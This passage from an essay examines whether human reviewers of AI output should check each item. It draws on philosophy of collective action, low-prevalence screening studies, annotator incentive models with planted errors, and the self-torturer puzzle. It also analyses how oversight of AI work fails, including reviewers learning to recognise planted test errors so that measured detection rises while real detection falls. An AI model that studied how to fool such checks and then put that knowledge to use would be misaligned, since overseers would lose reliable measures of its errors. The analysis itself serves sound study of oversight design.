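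On Christopher Kutz's account of complicity, as Nefsky summarizes it, a person takes part in a collective act if she intends to do her part in it, and she then shares in the authorship of the result. A second caseworker who reads the file could therefore say "we got this right" even if her colleague had already caught the error. Nefsky's objection to non-instrumental answers applies here too, since a useless reading of the file hardly counts as doing her part.

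Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren try to avoid that reply by dropping the intention. On their view, someone takes part in relieving the thirsty men simply by adding water to the cart, if enough others do too. Nefsky tests this with a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. Two lost hikers are starving. One passer-by has a five-dollar note, another has ten dollars and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars together, and adding the quarter wouldn't buy a fourth. Putting it in would add to the money that feeds the hikers, but Nefsky sees no moral reason to do so.

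If the first check were perfect, a second reading would be like the quarter. But real reviewers have colleagues who miss things, so another of Nefsky's objections matters more in their case. Nefsky objects that if any addition counts as taking part, adding a single drop of water counts as much as adding a pint. A five-second glance at the file would then make the caseworker a participant just as a six-minute reading would, so participation in this sense can't be what requires a careful check.

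Nefsky also compares Drops of Water with a case in which a reliable machine will fill the cart whatever anyone pours. She thinks people should have more reason to pour when the outcome is still open. In a later version of Wieland's view, the reason to contribute gets stronger as the group's success becomes more certain. In review, that would give the second checker the most reason to read when her colleague has almost certainly found everything, which seems backwards.

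Complicity might instead be a reason not to join in doing harm. Budolfson argues in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that this idea condemns far too much unless we specify which kinds of involvement count. Nearly everything people buy depends on oil companies that violate rights, yet buying some everyday products is surely permissible. A second checker is more closely linked to harm than a shopper is, because her approval helps send the letter. But she can avoid that link by refusing to approve the draft, so complicity doesn't by itself require her to read it.

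Fairness gives her a stronger reason. Budolfson notes that when other people are successfully providing a shared benefit, someone who gains from it may owe them a contribution. He thinks this rarely applies to shoppers, because they usually have no successful cooperation to exploit. Review teams often do cooperate successfully, and a caseworker who skims because her colleague reads everything is taking credit and pay for work that he does. But fairness requires only that she do her share, so he would have no complaint if they split the drafts and each checked half alone.

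A reviewer's role can require her to check a particular item carefully. If an employer asked a caseworker to read each file independently and she accepted, she owes that reading even when it will probably find nothing. The EU's rule on biometric matches creates a similar duty, because it requires a separate confirmation from the second person, who can't give one by glancing at the first person's answer.

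The second checker's duties can be unclear, though. One interviewee in the children's units said that managers had refused to drop the second signature for medicines taken by mouth, although no law required it. The managers evidently wanted something from the second nurse. But if they knew that staff had no time for a separate check and accepted the signatures anyway, they could hardly claim that every nurse who signed had promised one. The patient never agreed to that arrangement and may still expect the check.

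In a 2024 collection edited by Campbell and Torpman (*Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*), Olle Torpman argues that people have reason to avoid being to blame for harm as well as reason to prevent it. If an error gets through, a second checker who never looked can't excuse herself by pointing out that the first checker missed it too. In the same collection, Säde Hormio argues that what matters is whether a person's contributions over time fit her values. A reviewer who believes in careful review fails that test if she almost never does it, but may pass if she only skips an occasional file.

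### What an approval tells other people

Honesty is different from all of these because it concerns what the reviewer communicates. A nurse who adds the second signature to a medicine chart tells other staff that she has checked the dose. If she hasn't, she misleads them even if the dose is right. She can't excuse this by saying that a check would have found nothing, because she signed to say that she had checked.

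But the second checker can be honest without looking if she declines to sign or records exactly what she did, such as "calculation checked, medicine not seen". Honesty requires her to check carefully only if something else also applies, such as a duty to approve or reject every item. If the software offers only those two buttons and she has no time to read, she has no honest way to clear her queue, and the employer should provide one.

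How much an approval implies also depends on who relies on it. A developer working alone who approves an agent's command gives it permission to run, but doesn't tell anyone that she has read it. Approving a colleague's code change is more like signing a patient's chart, because other people take the approval to mean that she has read the change. If the nurses on a ward all know that the second signature is a formality, it may not mislead them, but it can still mislead a patient or an inspector.

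A false approval can also cause a later reviewer to miss errors. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of the remaining errors in drafts with one approval, but only 60% in drafts with two, because she reads those less closely. If a second caseworker approves a draft without reading it, the share of errors that escape the supervisor rises from 10% to 40%, so it would have been safer not to add the second approval.

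A reviewer who thinks the second check is pointless can say so. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that when many uncoordinated acts add up to serious harm, individuals should mainly work towards institutions that can reliably prevent it. The equivalent duty is easy to carry out in an office, which already has managers who can change its procedures. The caseworker can tell them that most second readings aren't worth the time they take, and ask them to drop the second approval or make the second reading independent.

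Honest records would help even before the managers decide. The two caseworkers each read five files in nine because neither knew what the other had done. If one marks a draft "not read" and the other sees this before the letter goes out, the second should read the file, because he knows that his reading is worth €6 and costs €4. If they do this for every draft, the pair misses 40% of errors instead of 44%, with fewer readings, although one of them never opens a file.

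## Baggage screeners and paid annotators, with rare errors and planted ones

A caseworker who reads every file finds a wrong draft only about once in 200. Airport officers who screen bags and radiologists who screen healthy women for cancer look for something rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate well below 1% in both jobs. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *k*, this means *d* falls along with *p*, so the value of a check falls faster than the error rate does.

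### Looking for a tool

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs of other objects, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture had none. In a later experiment with realistic X-ray images of bags, people missed 46% of the rare targets.

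Wolfe and colleagues suggested that a long run of correct "no" answers leads people to give up each search sooner, often before they have time to find a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected instead that many people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had twenty young adults search 1,400 pictures for a tool, and let half of the participants press another key to reverse their previous answer.

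People without the correction key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. People with the key at first missed 27% of the rare tools, but they noticed and corrected more than half of these misses just after answering, which lowered the rate to 10%.

Fleck and Mitroff's experiment was too small to support their conclusion that rarity doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rare. The rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people per group and twenty rare tools per person, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

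Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a study by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms but didn't answer "yes" any faster, so haste doesn't explain this result either. Their expectations seem to have changed how much evidence they wanted before answering. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual account, in which people searching for rare targets demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up sooner. Eye-tracking supports the second part, since people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

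Demanding stronger evidence when knives are rare is partly sensible. Suppose a screener notices a shape that is twenty times as likely to appear in a bag with a knife as in one without. If half of all bags contain a knife, the chance that this one does is 95%. If one bag in a hundred does, the chance is only 17%. She is right to be less sure in the second case, but she should still stop the bag if missing a knife is more than five times as bad as an unnecessary search, as it presumably is at an airport.

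### Professionals miss rare targets too

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result, or Wolfe's, applied much to radiologists. Their participants answered in under three seconds, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and is less likely to press a key by reflex.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, where half the cases had cancer.

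Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a study session differs from a working day in other ways. People who expect many cancers may also report more cancers that aren't there. But the result makes it hard to attribute the effect merely to students pressing keys too fast.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that airport officers also miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. The officers examined five sets of X-rayed bags, and weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when weapons were rare again. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers,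 too, are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

### Unable to see, or no longer trying

It is hard to say whether the radiologists' misses were failures of diligence. In the session, they could find most of the cancers they had missed in the clinic, so the images contained enough information and the radiologists had enough skill. But nothing suggests that they had stopped caring.

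In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues that perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening are missed because of how people search for rare things, not because of bad images or careless radiologists. He thinks we have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this, so reminding yourself that the search is important doesn't help much. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment fits his view. They warned participants that tools would be rare and told them to resist answering "no" automatically, but the group without a correction key still missed 31%.

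Motivation makes some difference, though. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. A target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward.

The person searching also decides when to stop. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance studies used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a screening image stays up until the reader moves on. A radiologist who stops early because she rarely finds anything is therefore acting somewhat like the caseworker who leaves a file unopened, except that the radiologist doesn't know her check was incomplete.

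An employer can tell these problems apart by changing one condition at a time. Suppose a screener misses a third of hidden knives. If she misses just as many when knives are common and she is paid for each one she finds, she needs training or better images. If the pay alone fixes the problem, she had stopped trying. If the pay makes little difference but she finds a much larger share of the knives when they are common, she was already trying, and telling her to concentrate will probably not help.

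Approval fatigue in coding could involve any of these. Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command that came later in a session, but each tester saw only one, so the test couldn't show how they would have done if dangerous commands had been common.

A correction key like Fleck and Mitroff's could be an easy way to help people who notice an error just after approving it. The benefits office sends its letters at night, so it could let caseworkers reverse any approval until then. This wouldn't help a caseworker who approved a letter without opening the file.

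### Projected threat images

Checkpoint officers may never see a real bomb, so threat image projection software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to images of passengers' bags. The officer has to decide whether to raise the alarm. The software then notifies her that the weapon was artificial, or that she missed it. According to Wolfe and colleagues, authorities treat the rate of these images as sensitive because an attacker might find it useful.

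Officers come across so few real bombs that it is hard to measure directly whether the images help find them. Laboratory work gives some reason to doubt that simply making threats more frequent would help. If the software adds a weapon to one bag in fifty, the officer sees weapons in 2% of bags. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 31% of tools when tools appeared that often. To match the conditions in which people searched well, the software would have to put weapons in about half the bags, which would nearly stop the queue.

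Concentrating the weapons may work better than spreading them out. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right, though this also increased false alarms. This result and the airport officers' improvement after the fourth set of bags suggest giving each officer a short practice session before a shift in which weapons are common.

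The kind of target also matters, since adding common targets did not help people find different, rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players screened bags for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An officer who practises on artificial handguns may therefore get no better at spotting an unusual explosive. In the benefits office, planting wrong income figures might not help caseworkers notice that the AI has left a child out of the household.

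*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in a simulation that planted cancers did not improve sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, over double screening. This result leaves open whether planted cancers would help someone who screens alone.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If the benefits office planted errors in 2% of its drafts, a caseworker would see about 350 a year, enough to estimate her *d* to within about five percentage points. The office could then estimate *p* too. If a caseworker finds 60% of the planted errors and corrects 53 real ones, her drafts probably contained about 88 real errors (53/0.6). The manager learns roughly how many wrong letters went out, and nobody has to reread the approved drafts.

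That estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the planted errors are cruder, she might find 90% of them but still only 60% of the real ones. The same calculation would then give 59 real errors instead of 88, and the manager would think 6 wrong letters had gone out when 35 had.

### Paying annotators for accuracy

Seeing errors often and getting feedback help a person who is trying to find them. Economists have focused on people who would try only if it paid. Their usual example is an annotator, a worker who labels data, for instance by drawing a box around each pedestrian in a photograph. Now an AI model often proposes the label, and the annotator corrects it if necessary.

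In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that better AI makes it more expensive to keep such workers checking. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm might therefore rationally delay a better system, use it without review and accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one because it keeps people engaged.

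Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend this result. In their model, the AI's label is wrong with probability *p*, and the annotator chooses how much effort *e* to make, from 0 to 1. More effort raises *d*, her chance of finding and correcting a wrong label, but it also costs her more. In a simple version, *d* equals *e* and the effort costs *e*²/2, here in euros. Her finished label is wrong only if the AI made an error and she missed it, so it is right with probability

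1 − *p*(1 − *e*)

If the firm pays her *R* for each correct label and nothing for a wrong one, her expected gain is

*R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2

More effort raises the annotator's expected pay at the rate *pR* and her cost at the rate *e*, so she increases her effort until *e* = *pR*. To keep her effort at 0.5, the firm must therefore pay 0.5/*p* for each correct label.

| AI labels that are wrong (*p*) | Pay per correct label | Expected pay with effort 0.5 | Expected pay with no effort |
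|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €5 | €4.75 | €4.50 |
| 1% | €50 | €49.75 | €49.50 |
| 0.1% | €500 | €499.75 | €499.50 |

An annotator who approves everything earns almost as much as one who checks. In each row, effort adds 25 cents to her expected pay and costs her 12.5 cents. The firm spends nearly all of its money paying her for labels that the AI got right.

Auditing a random sample of her labels doesn't solve this, because the AI was right about most of the sample too. Yin and colleagues assume that workers care only about their average earnings and that the firm wants to keep effort above some minimum. They prove that under any scheme in which pay rises linearly with correct labels, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*.

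They then consider any pay rule that depends only on which labels are right, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other workers. Write *x* for the share of labels that are right and *w*(*x*) for the pay. As the AI improves, *x* gets close to 1 whatever the annotator does, and her effort can raise it only slightly. For that slight rise to be worth her trouble, pay has to climb very steeply. Its slope must be at least *C*/(1 − *x*), where *C* is a constant that depends on how much effort the firm wants. Adding up those slopes gives pay of at least *C* × ln(1/(1 − *x*)). Since the share of wrong labels can't exceed *p*, this is at least

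*C* × ln(1/*p*)

for a worker who cares only about her average earnings. It still grows without limit, but far more slowly than in the table. Between an error rate of 10% and one of 0.1%, this minimum triples, while the simple reward per label rises a hundredfold.

### What the result assumes

The proof requires a single pay rule that keeps the annotator trying at every value of *p*. A firm that knows *p* can choose a rule for that value, for example by paying for large batches. Suppose *p* is 0.1% and the firm pays €824 for a batch of 1,000 labels if all of them are right, and nothing otherwise. The annotator's best effort is again 0.5, but her expected pay is now about 50 cents a label instead of €500. This works because a batch of that size contains one AI error on average, so her effort often determines whether she gets paid.

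Paying only when a whole batch is right has drawbacks. Even if the annotator makes that effort, she has a 39% chance of earning nothing for the batch, and the firm has to find out whether all 1,000 labels are right. If the AI improves again and *p* falls to 0.01%, nine batches in ten contain no AI error, and the firm has to pay about €5 a label. So for any fixed batch size, the required pay rises again as the AI improves, but the figure of €500 a label comes from one simple scheme and is not what human attention costs in general.

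The model also excludes fines. In principle, a fine of €500 for each wrong label gives the annotator the same reason to check as a reward of €500 for each right one. At an error rate of 0.1% and an effort of 0.5, she would pay an average of 25 cents a label in fines, and a basic rate of 37.5 cents a label would cover both the fines and her effort. But one mistake would cost her the pay for more than 1,300 labels, and few people would accept such a job.

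### A bonus on planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying annotators to correct them. With probability ρ, the software shows the annotator a deliberately wrong label, and she gets a bonus *b* if she corrects it. Annotation researchers call the planted item a sentinel task. The annotator knows how often sentinel tasks appear, but not which items they are.

Her expected bonus for an item is ρ*be*, so a little more effort earns her ρ*b*. She makes the effort at which this equals the extra cost, which is now

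*e* = ρ*b*

Her effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is €10, her effort is 0.5, whether the AI is wrong on one label in ten or one in a thousand. The bonuses cost the firm an average of 25 cents an item, on top of any basic pay. Effort added the same 25 cents to her pay in the table, but there the firm could provide it only by also paying hundreds of euros for the AI's correct labels.

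The bonus also gives the caseworker a reason to read each file, but that reason is her own pay. If one draft in 200 contains a real error and she has a 60% chance of finding it, reading helps an applicant about once in 333 files. If 5% of the drafts also contained planted errors, and she found them at the same rate, reading would earn her a bonus about once in 33 files. A caseworker who reads for the applicants' sake gains nothing from this, because a planted error doesn't threaten anyone's allowance.

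If the benefits office added planted drafts equal to 5% of its normal queue, each caseworker would have 880 more to read a year, which would take 88 hours and cost about €3,500 at €40 an hour. Her reading prevents roughly €106,000 of losses, so the planted drafts would be cheap if she would otherwise stop reading. The office would also need to block every planted refusal she missed, so that no family received a deliberately wrong letter.

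### When workers recognise the plants

The annotator checks every item because any item could earn her a bonus. If she can recognise the planted errors, she has no reason to check the other items. Yin and colleagues show that if she can recognise only some of them, the incentive is weaker but remains, because it depends on how likely she thinks an ordinary-looking item is to contain a planted error.

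The loss can be large, and the firm may not see it. Suppose she recognises 80% of the planted errors at a glance. Only about 1% of the remaining items contain a planted error, so her effort on them falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. She corrects all the planted errors she recognises and a tenth of the rest. The manager therefore records her finding 82% of planted errors, up from 50%, while her chance of finding a real one has fallen from 50% to 10%.

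Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make the planted errors convincing. A firm can alter correct AI output, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own. Or it can reuse real AI errors that annotators have corrected. These look natural, but they leave out the errors that nobody notices, and they may become dated when the firm moves to a new model that makes different mistakes. Yin and colleagues recommend mixing the two kinds.

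They add that a planted error can differ from a real one as long as it takes the same work to find. In proofreading, most of the effort goes into reading carefully, and mistakes are easy to fix once someone has seen them. A planted error can therefore still give people a reason to read carefully if it is unusually easy to fix, but not if it stands out on the page.

### Whether people behave like the model

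The annotator in the model cares only about money and effort, and knows *p*, ρ and how much her effort helps. Real reviewers often know none of these. Some care about the result, and others act on principle, like the people who refused money in exchange for a mouse's death even when they thought refusing would make no difference. Such reviewers may need no bonus and could resent the tests. A bonus may also have no effect on a reviewer who approves by habit and rarely thinks about the money.

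Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data, and it reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70 to 80% less money. But they simulated the workers, who responded to pay as the theory predicts. In a further test, the workers responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the firm expected, and the scheme still beat the alternatives. These results show that the scheme saves money if people behave more or less like the model.

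Wolfe's screening experiments suggest that people who are trying equally hard find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, whereas in the model a given effort always finds the same share. Planting errors in 5% of items might therefore give an annotator enough reason to look but still leave errors too rare for her to find them reliably. The firm could add short bursts of planted errors with feedback, but it would have to tell her which items were practice, or she would overestimate how often the AI goes wrong.

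Recent experiments on AI review have used planted errors mainly to measure attention. Anthropic planted a dangerous command, and Hossain and colleagues showed their volunteers unsafe requests. Neither experiment tested whether paying people a bonus for finding planted errors leads them to find more real ones.

The benefits office could test that by planting errors for all its caseworkers but paying a randomly chosen half of them for the planted errors they find. Auditors would then reread the approved drafts and count the real errors each group had missed. The office would need about 150 real errors in each group to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%. If one draft in 200 is wrong, each group would have to review 30,000 drafts, which would take forty caseworkers about two weeks, and the auditors would need time as well. Counting only planted errors would take much less work, but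 caseworkers who had learned to recognise those errors would score well even if they missed real ones.

### How much checking to pay for

A bonus that doesn't depend on *p* can also keep people checking too hard when errors are rare. In the simple version of the model, extra effort saves the firm *pL* and costs *e*, so the best effort is *pL*. If a wrong label costs the firm €5, the best effort is 0.5 when 10% of the AI's labels are wrong, but only 0.05 when 1% are. If the firm kept planting errors in 5% of items and paying €10 for each one caught, effort would stay at 0.5 even at the 1% error rate, ten times the best level.

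Paying €5 for each correct label would lead the annotator to choose the right effort in both cases, because she would gain or lose as much as the firm does. Her effort falls as the AI improves, which is what the firm should want. Accuracy-based pay causes serious trouble only when the loss from an error is so large that careful checking stays worthwhile at a very low *p*. At an error rate of 0.1%, an effort of 0.5 is right if a wrong label costs €500, and no firm can pay €500 for every correct one.

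In that situation, planted errors are a much cheaper way to get careful checking, but the firm has to match the bonus to the risk. If 5% of items contain planted errors, the right bonus is *pL*/0.05, which is €10 when *p* is 0.1% and *L* is €500, and €1 if *L* is only €50. If errors cluster in certain kinds of item, the firm can also raise the bonus for those items and lower it for others. Yin and colleagues allow for this by letting both the bonus and the share of planted errors vary with difficulty. Bastani and Cachon similarly recommend AI whose weak spots people can predict, because people can then check only those tasks.

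## A long queue of checks and the puzzle of the self-torturer

A bonus for catching planted errors gives a reviewer a reason to check each item as it arrives. Without one, she might look for a reason in the queue as a whole. Although skipping any one check seems harmless, skipping them all does not, so perhaps she should adopt a policy for the whole queue instead of deciding item by item whether to check. Whether that would change anything depends on how the effects of her checks combine.

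Suppose a coding agent leaves a programmer 300 small changes to approve. One change in 2,000 contains a serious error, a check finds half of those errors, and a missed error takes 2,400 minutes (a 40-hour week) to fix. Each check then saves an average of *pdL* = (1/2,000) × 0.5 × 2,400 = 0.6 minutes. If a check takes half a minute, every check is worth doing, with a net gain of 0.1 minutes each. If it takes a minute, no check is worth doing, because each one loses 0.4 minutes.

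As a single policy, the 300 checks save an average of 180 minutes of repairs and take 150 minutes at the faster speed or 300 at the slower. The policy therefore gains half an hour at the faster speed and loses two hours at the slower, in each case 300 times the figure for one check. Checking half the changes gains or loses half as much. When effects simply add up, judging the checks one at a time gives the same answer as judging them as a policy.

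The queue can still look more alarming than any single change in it. Each change has a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a serious error, but the chance that at least one of the 300 does is about 14%. Checking them all would only reduce the chance of an error getting through to about 7%. At a minute per check, the programmer would spend five hours checking to save an average of three hours.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman find this all-or-nothing result troubling in a similar case. They suppose that each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing a mutation that leads to lung cancer, so every decision to smoke is identical. Under orthodox rational choice theory, a rational person has consistent preferences and picks the act with the highest expected value. A smoker whose tastes don't change should therefore smoke at every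 opportunity or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she could also rationally smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

The all-or-nothing answer is easier to accept in the programmer's case, because her gains and losses are both measured in minutes. A smoker, by contrast, might reasonably think that no number of enjoyable cigarettes makes up for an early death, yet accept a tiny risk of dying early for a single cigarette.

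### When a policy can add something

A policy can improve on item-by-item reasoning under several conditions:

- The harm is not the sum of the single effects. A codebase might survive any one careless approval and still be ruined by a thousand.
- The programmer misjudges *p*. If a check takes half a minute, it breaks even when one change in 2,400 is wrong. A programmer who guesses one in 3,000 will skip every check, although the true rate is one in 2,000. Telling those two rates apart takes an audit of roughly 70,000 changes, which a large company can manage and she can't.
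- Deciding takes time. If she spends 12 seconds considering whether each change deserves a check, she loses an hour over the queue, which is twice what checking everything would gain.
- She expects to be tempted. In the morning she may see that the checks are worthwhile, and by late afternoon want to skip them anyway.
- Other people respond. Colleagues may instruct their agents more carefully if they know that someone will read the result.

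Misjudgement, time spent deciding and temptation are the reviewer's limitations, and a reviewer without them would do just as well deciding item by item as following a policy. When other people respond to a policy, each check has effects that *pdL* leaves out. The hardest condition is harm that isn't the sum of the harms from individual items, because philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect item-by-item reasoner would avoid it.

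In simple cases she would. Suppose mistakes build on one another, so that skipping *s* checks loses 0.002*s*² minutes. Skipping all 300 loses 180 minutes, as before, but the first skip loses almost nothing and the last loses 1.2 minutes. If a check takes half a minute, the programmer should skip 125, which saves about 31 minutes compared with checking everything. If she judges every skip as though it were her first, she will skip all 300 and end up 30 minutes worse off than if she had skipped none. She can avoid this without a policy if she keeps count, because she will notice that the 126th skip loses slightly more than the half-minute it saves.

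Keeping count works only if some skip costs more than it saves. In the puzzle of the self-torturer, no step seems to.

### Quinn's self-torturer

*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes the philosopher Warren Quinn's original version of the puzzle. A man agrees to wear a medical device that applies an electric current to his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, in steps so small that he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Each week he may try out different settings. He must then return the dial to where it was, and either leave it there or advance it by one step for $10,000. He can never undo an advance. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in constant pain for the rest of his life, and he would gladly return the money to get rid of the device.

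The self-torturer's case resembles that of Kagan's victim, who is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, except that one person makes all thousand choices and suffers the result. At each step he seems to have good reason to go on, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse, but continuing to the end is clearly a mistake.

His preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Orthodox theory requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. By that standard the man is irrational before he touches the dial. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this verdict needs more explanation, because his preferences look so ordinary. Most people want more money but wouldn't accept lifelong agony for any amount of it.

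Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defend the orthodox theory by denying that every step is harmless. Suppose the self-torturer describes the pain at each setting many times during a trial period. At one setting he might say "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time. At the next, the figures might be 96% and 4%. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, even though he can't feel the difference on any one occasion. At some point the extra expected pain will no longer be worth the money.

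Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the man may care only about how he feels now, and that his descriptions on other occasions don't show that he feels any difference now. They also object that the defence gives the wrong answer about one-off choices. If the money stops being worth it at some exact setting, it isn't worth it there even for someone who chooses only once. They imagine that scientists offer Barry, whose bad back already hurts as much as the device would at a late setting, $100,000 to take a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't feel. It would be odd to call him irrational for accepting.

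They conclude that a good solution must let a person take the money in any isolated choice but require him to stop at some point in the series, a principle they call Non-Segmentation. A defender of orthodox theory can reject it only by insisting that a large sum of money is sometimes not worth accepting a difference nobody can feel.

### A reviewer whose aim is vague

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that puzzles like Quinn's are common because most of our projects are vague. They call a project vague if it has no definite moment of completion and its success depends on a pattern of actions over time. Their main example is writing a book.

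A programmer has such a project if she wants to keep a codebase sound, so that her colleagues can understand it and change it safely. Suppose the changes in her queue contain no serious errors, but some are clumsy because the agent copied a function instead of reusing it, or gave one thing two names. Approving one of these unread saves her half a minute, and nobody can tell that the codebase has become harder to work with. After several thousand such approvals, nobody can change anything without breaking something else, and she would gladly give back the time she saved to undo them.

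Staying competent to judge the code is a similar aim. Skipping one change doesn't noticeably weaken her grasp of the code, but if she never reads any changes, she will eventually be unable to tell a good one from a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues argued that oversight can erode the overseer's competence in this way.

Tenenbaum and Raffman list five features of writing a book. For the programmer, they become:

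- Keeping the codebase sound takes many careful readings.
- She could have skipped any one of those readings and still kept it sound.
- She would often prefer to do something else, because this reading is so unlikely to matter.
- If she skipped a reading every time she preferred to, the codebase would become unsound.
- She would rather do every reading than let that happen.

The fifth may be false. If the readings took all day, she might prefer to let the code get messy and rebuild it every few years. She would then have to give up the project or settle for a more modest one.

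The comparison with the self-torturer fails in two other ways. Unlike the self-torturer, a programmer can reverse the damage by spending a month tidying the code or relearning how it works. This makes skipping early readings less reckless, though the repair may take longer than the readings would have. Also, a clumsy change may do a small, definite harm, such as wasting three minutes of a colleague's time next year. If every change is like that, the harms add up and *pdL* handles them well. Much of what programmers call decay may be the sum of small harms that nobody recorded.

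Unlike the settings on the self-torturer's dial, some changes in a real queue could do serious damage by themselves, such as one that exposes customers' passwords. Reading such changes "often enough" is too weak a standard, because the reviewer could skip a harmful one.

The self-torturer harms only himself, while a reviewer's mistakes often harm other people. A family wrongly refused a housing allowance is not helped by the caseworker having read plenty of other files. The caseworker presumably aims to get each decision right, so each wrong one is a failure. The idea of a vague project therefore suits the codebase, or a reviewer's own skill, much better than the benefits queue.

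### Enough readings, and no particular one

Tenenbaum and Raffman take the familiar principle that a rational person takes the means her ends require, and apply it to vague projects. Writing a book requires enough writing, but not writing at four o'clock this Sunday. So a person writing a book must write often enough, and on any one occasion she is *permitted* to write even if she would prefer to read the newspaper and could do so without endangering the book.

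They compare this with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. The shopper can skip any of the first six, but if she skips them all, she has to stop at the seventh. A vague project, such as writing a book, has no clear last chance to act. An author who never writes enough won't finish an acceptable book, but she can't identify a moment when one more minute with the newspaper made the difference.

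The permission applies only if the person expects several chances to perform an act of this kind and knows that the project will fail if she never does, though no single act is necessary or sufficient for its success. More urgent matters can override the permission. For example, an author may not type a few more pages while someone she loves is trapped in a burning building.

The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living relatively free of pain. The second permits him to refuse an offer, but if he refused every offer, he would fail at the first. He acts rationally if he stops at any point where he has an acceptable amount of money and acceptable freedom from pain. Barry has no such permission, because he faces only one offer and taking it doesn't threaten his project of avoiding pain. This is how Tenenbaum and Raffman's account satisfies Non-Segmentation.

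If the self-torturer turns the dial all the way to 1,000, he has been irrational, even though no single turn was irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality".

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, extends the idea into a general theory, the Extended Theory of Rationality. Orthodox theory starts from a person's preferences at a moment, whereas Tenenbaum starts from actions that take time, such as baking a cake. In his example, a baker takes a break to listen to the radio. Listening for another millisecond never ruins the cake, so at each moment she may prefer to go on listening, but if she never stops, there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that she may set aside her preference at a given moment for the sake of the cake, and that she must do so often enough to get it baked.

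How rational someone is over a period therefore doesn't depend only on how rational she is at each moment. Tenenbaum calls this the nonsupervenience thesis. He also concludes that aiming for "enough" is the right ideal even for someone with unlimited time to think. The baker can't find the best combination of cake and radio, because one more millisecond of radio would always be slightly better.

On this view, a programmer can approve 300 clumsy changes unread without making a mistake in any one approval, and still have acted irrationally over the month. Likewise, even if a reviewer may permissibly skip any one check, it doesn't follow that she may skip a whole year's queue. Nefsky reached a similar conclusion about moral obligations such as driving less. Tenenbaum's version concerns only a person's own aims, so it applies to the programmer even if she owes nobody a careful reading.

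### Andreou's account of an acceptable result

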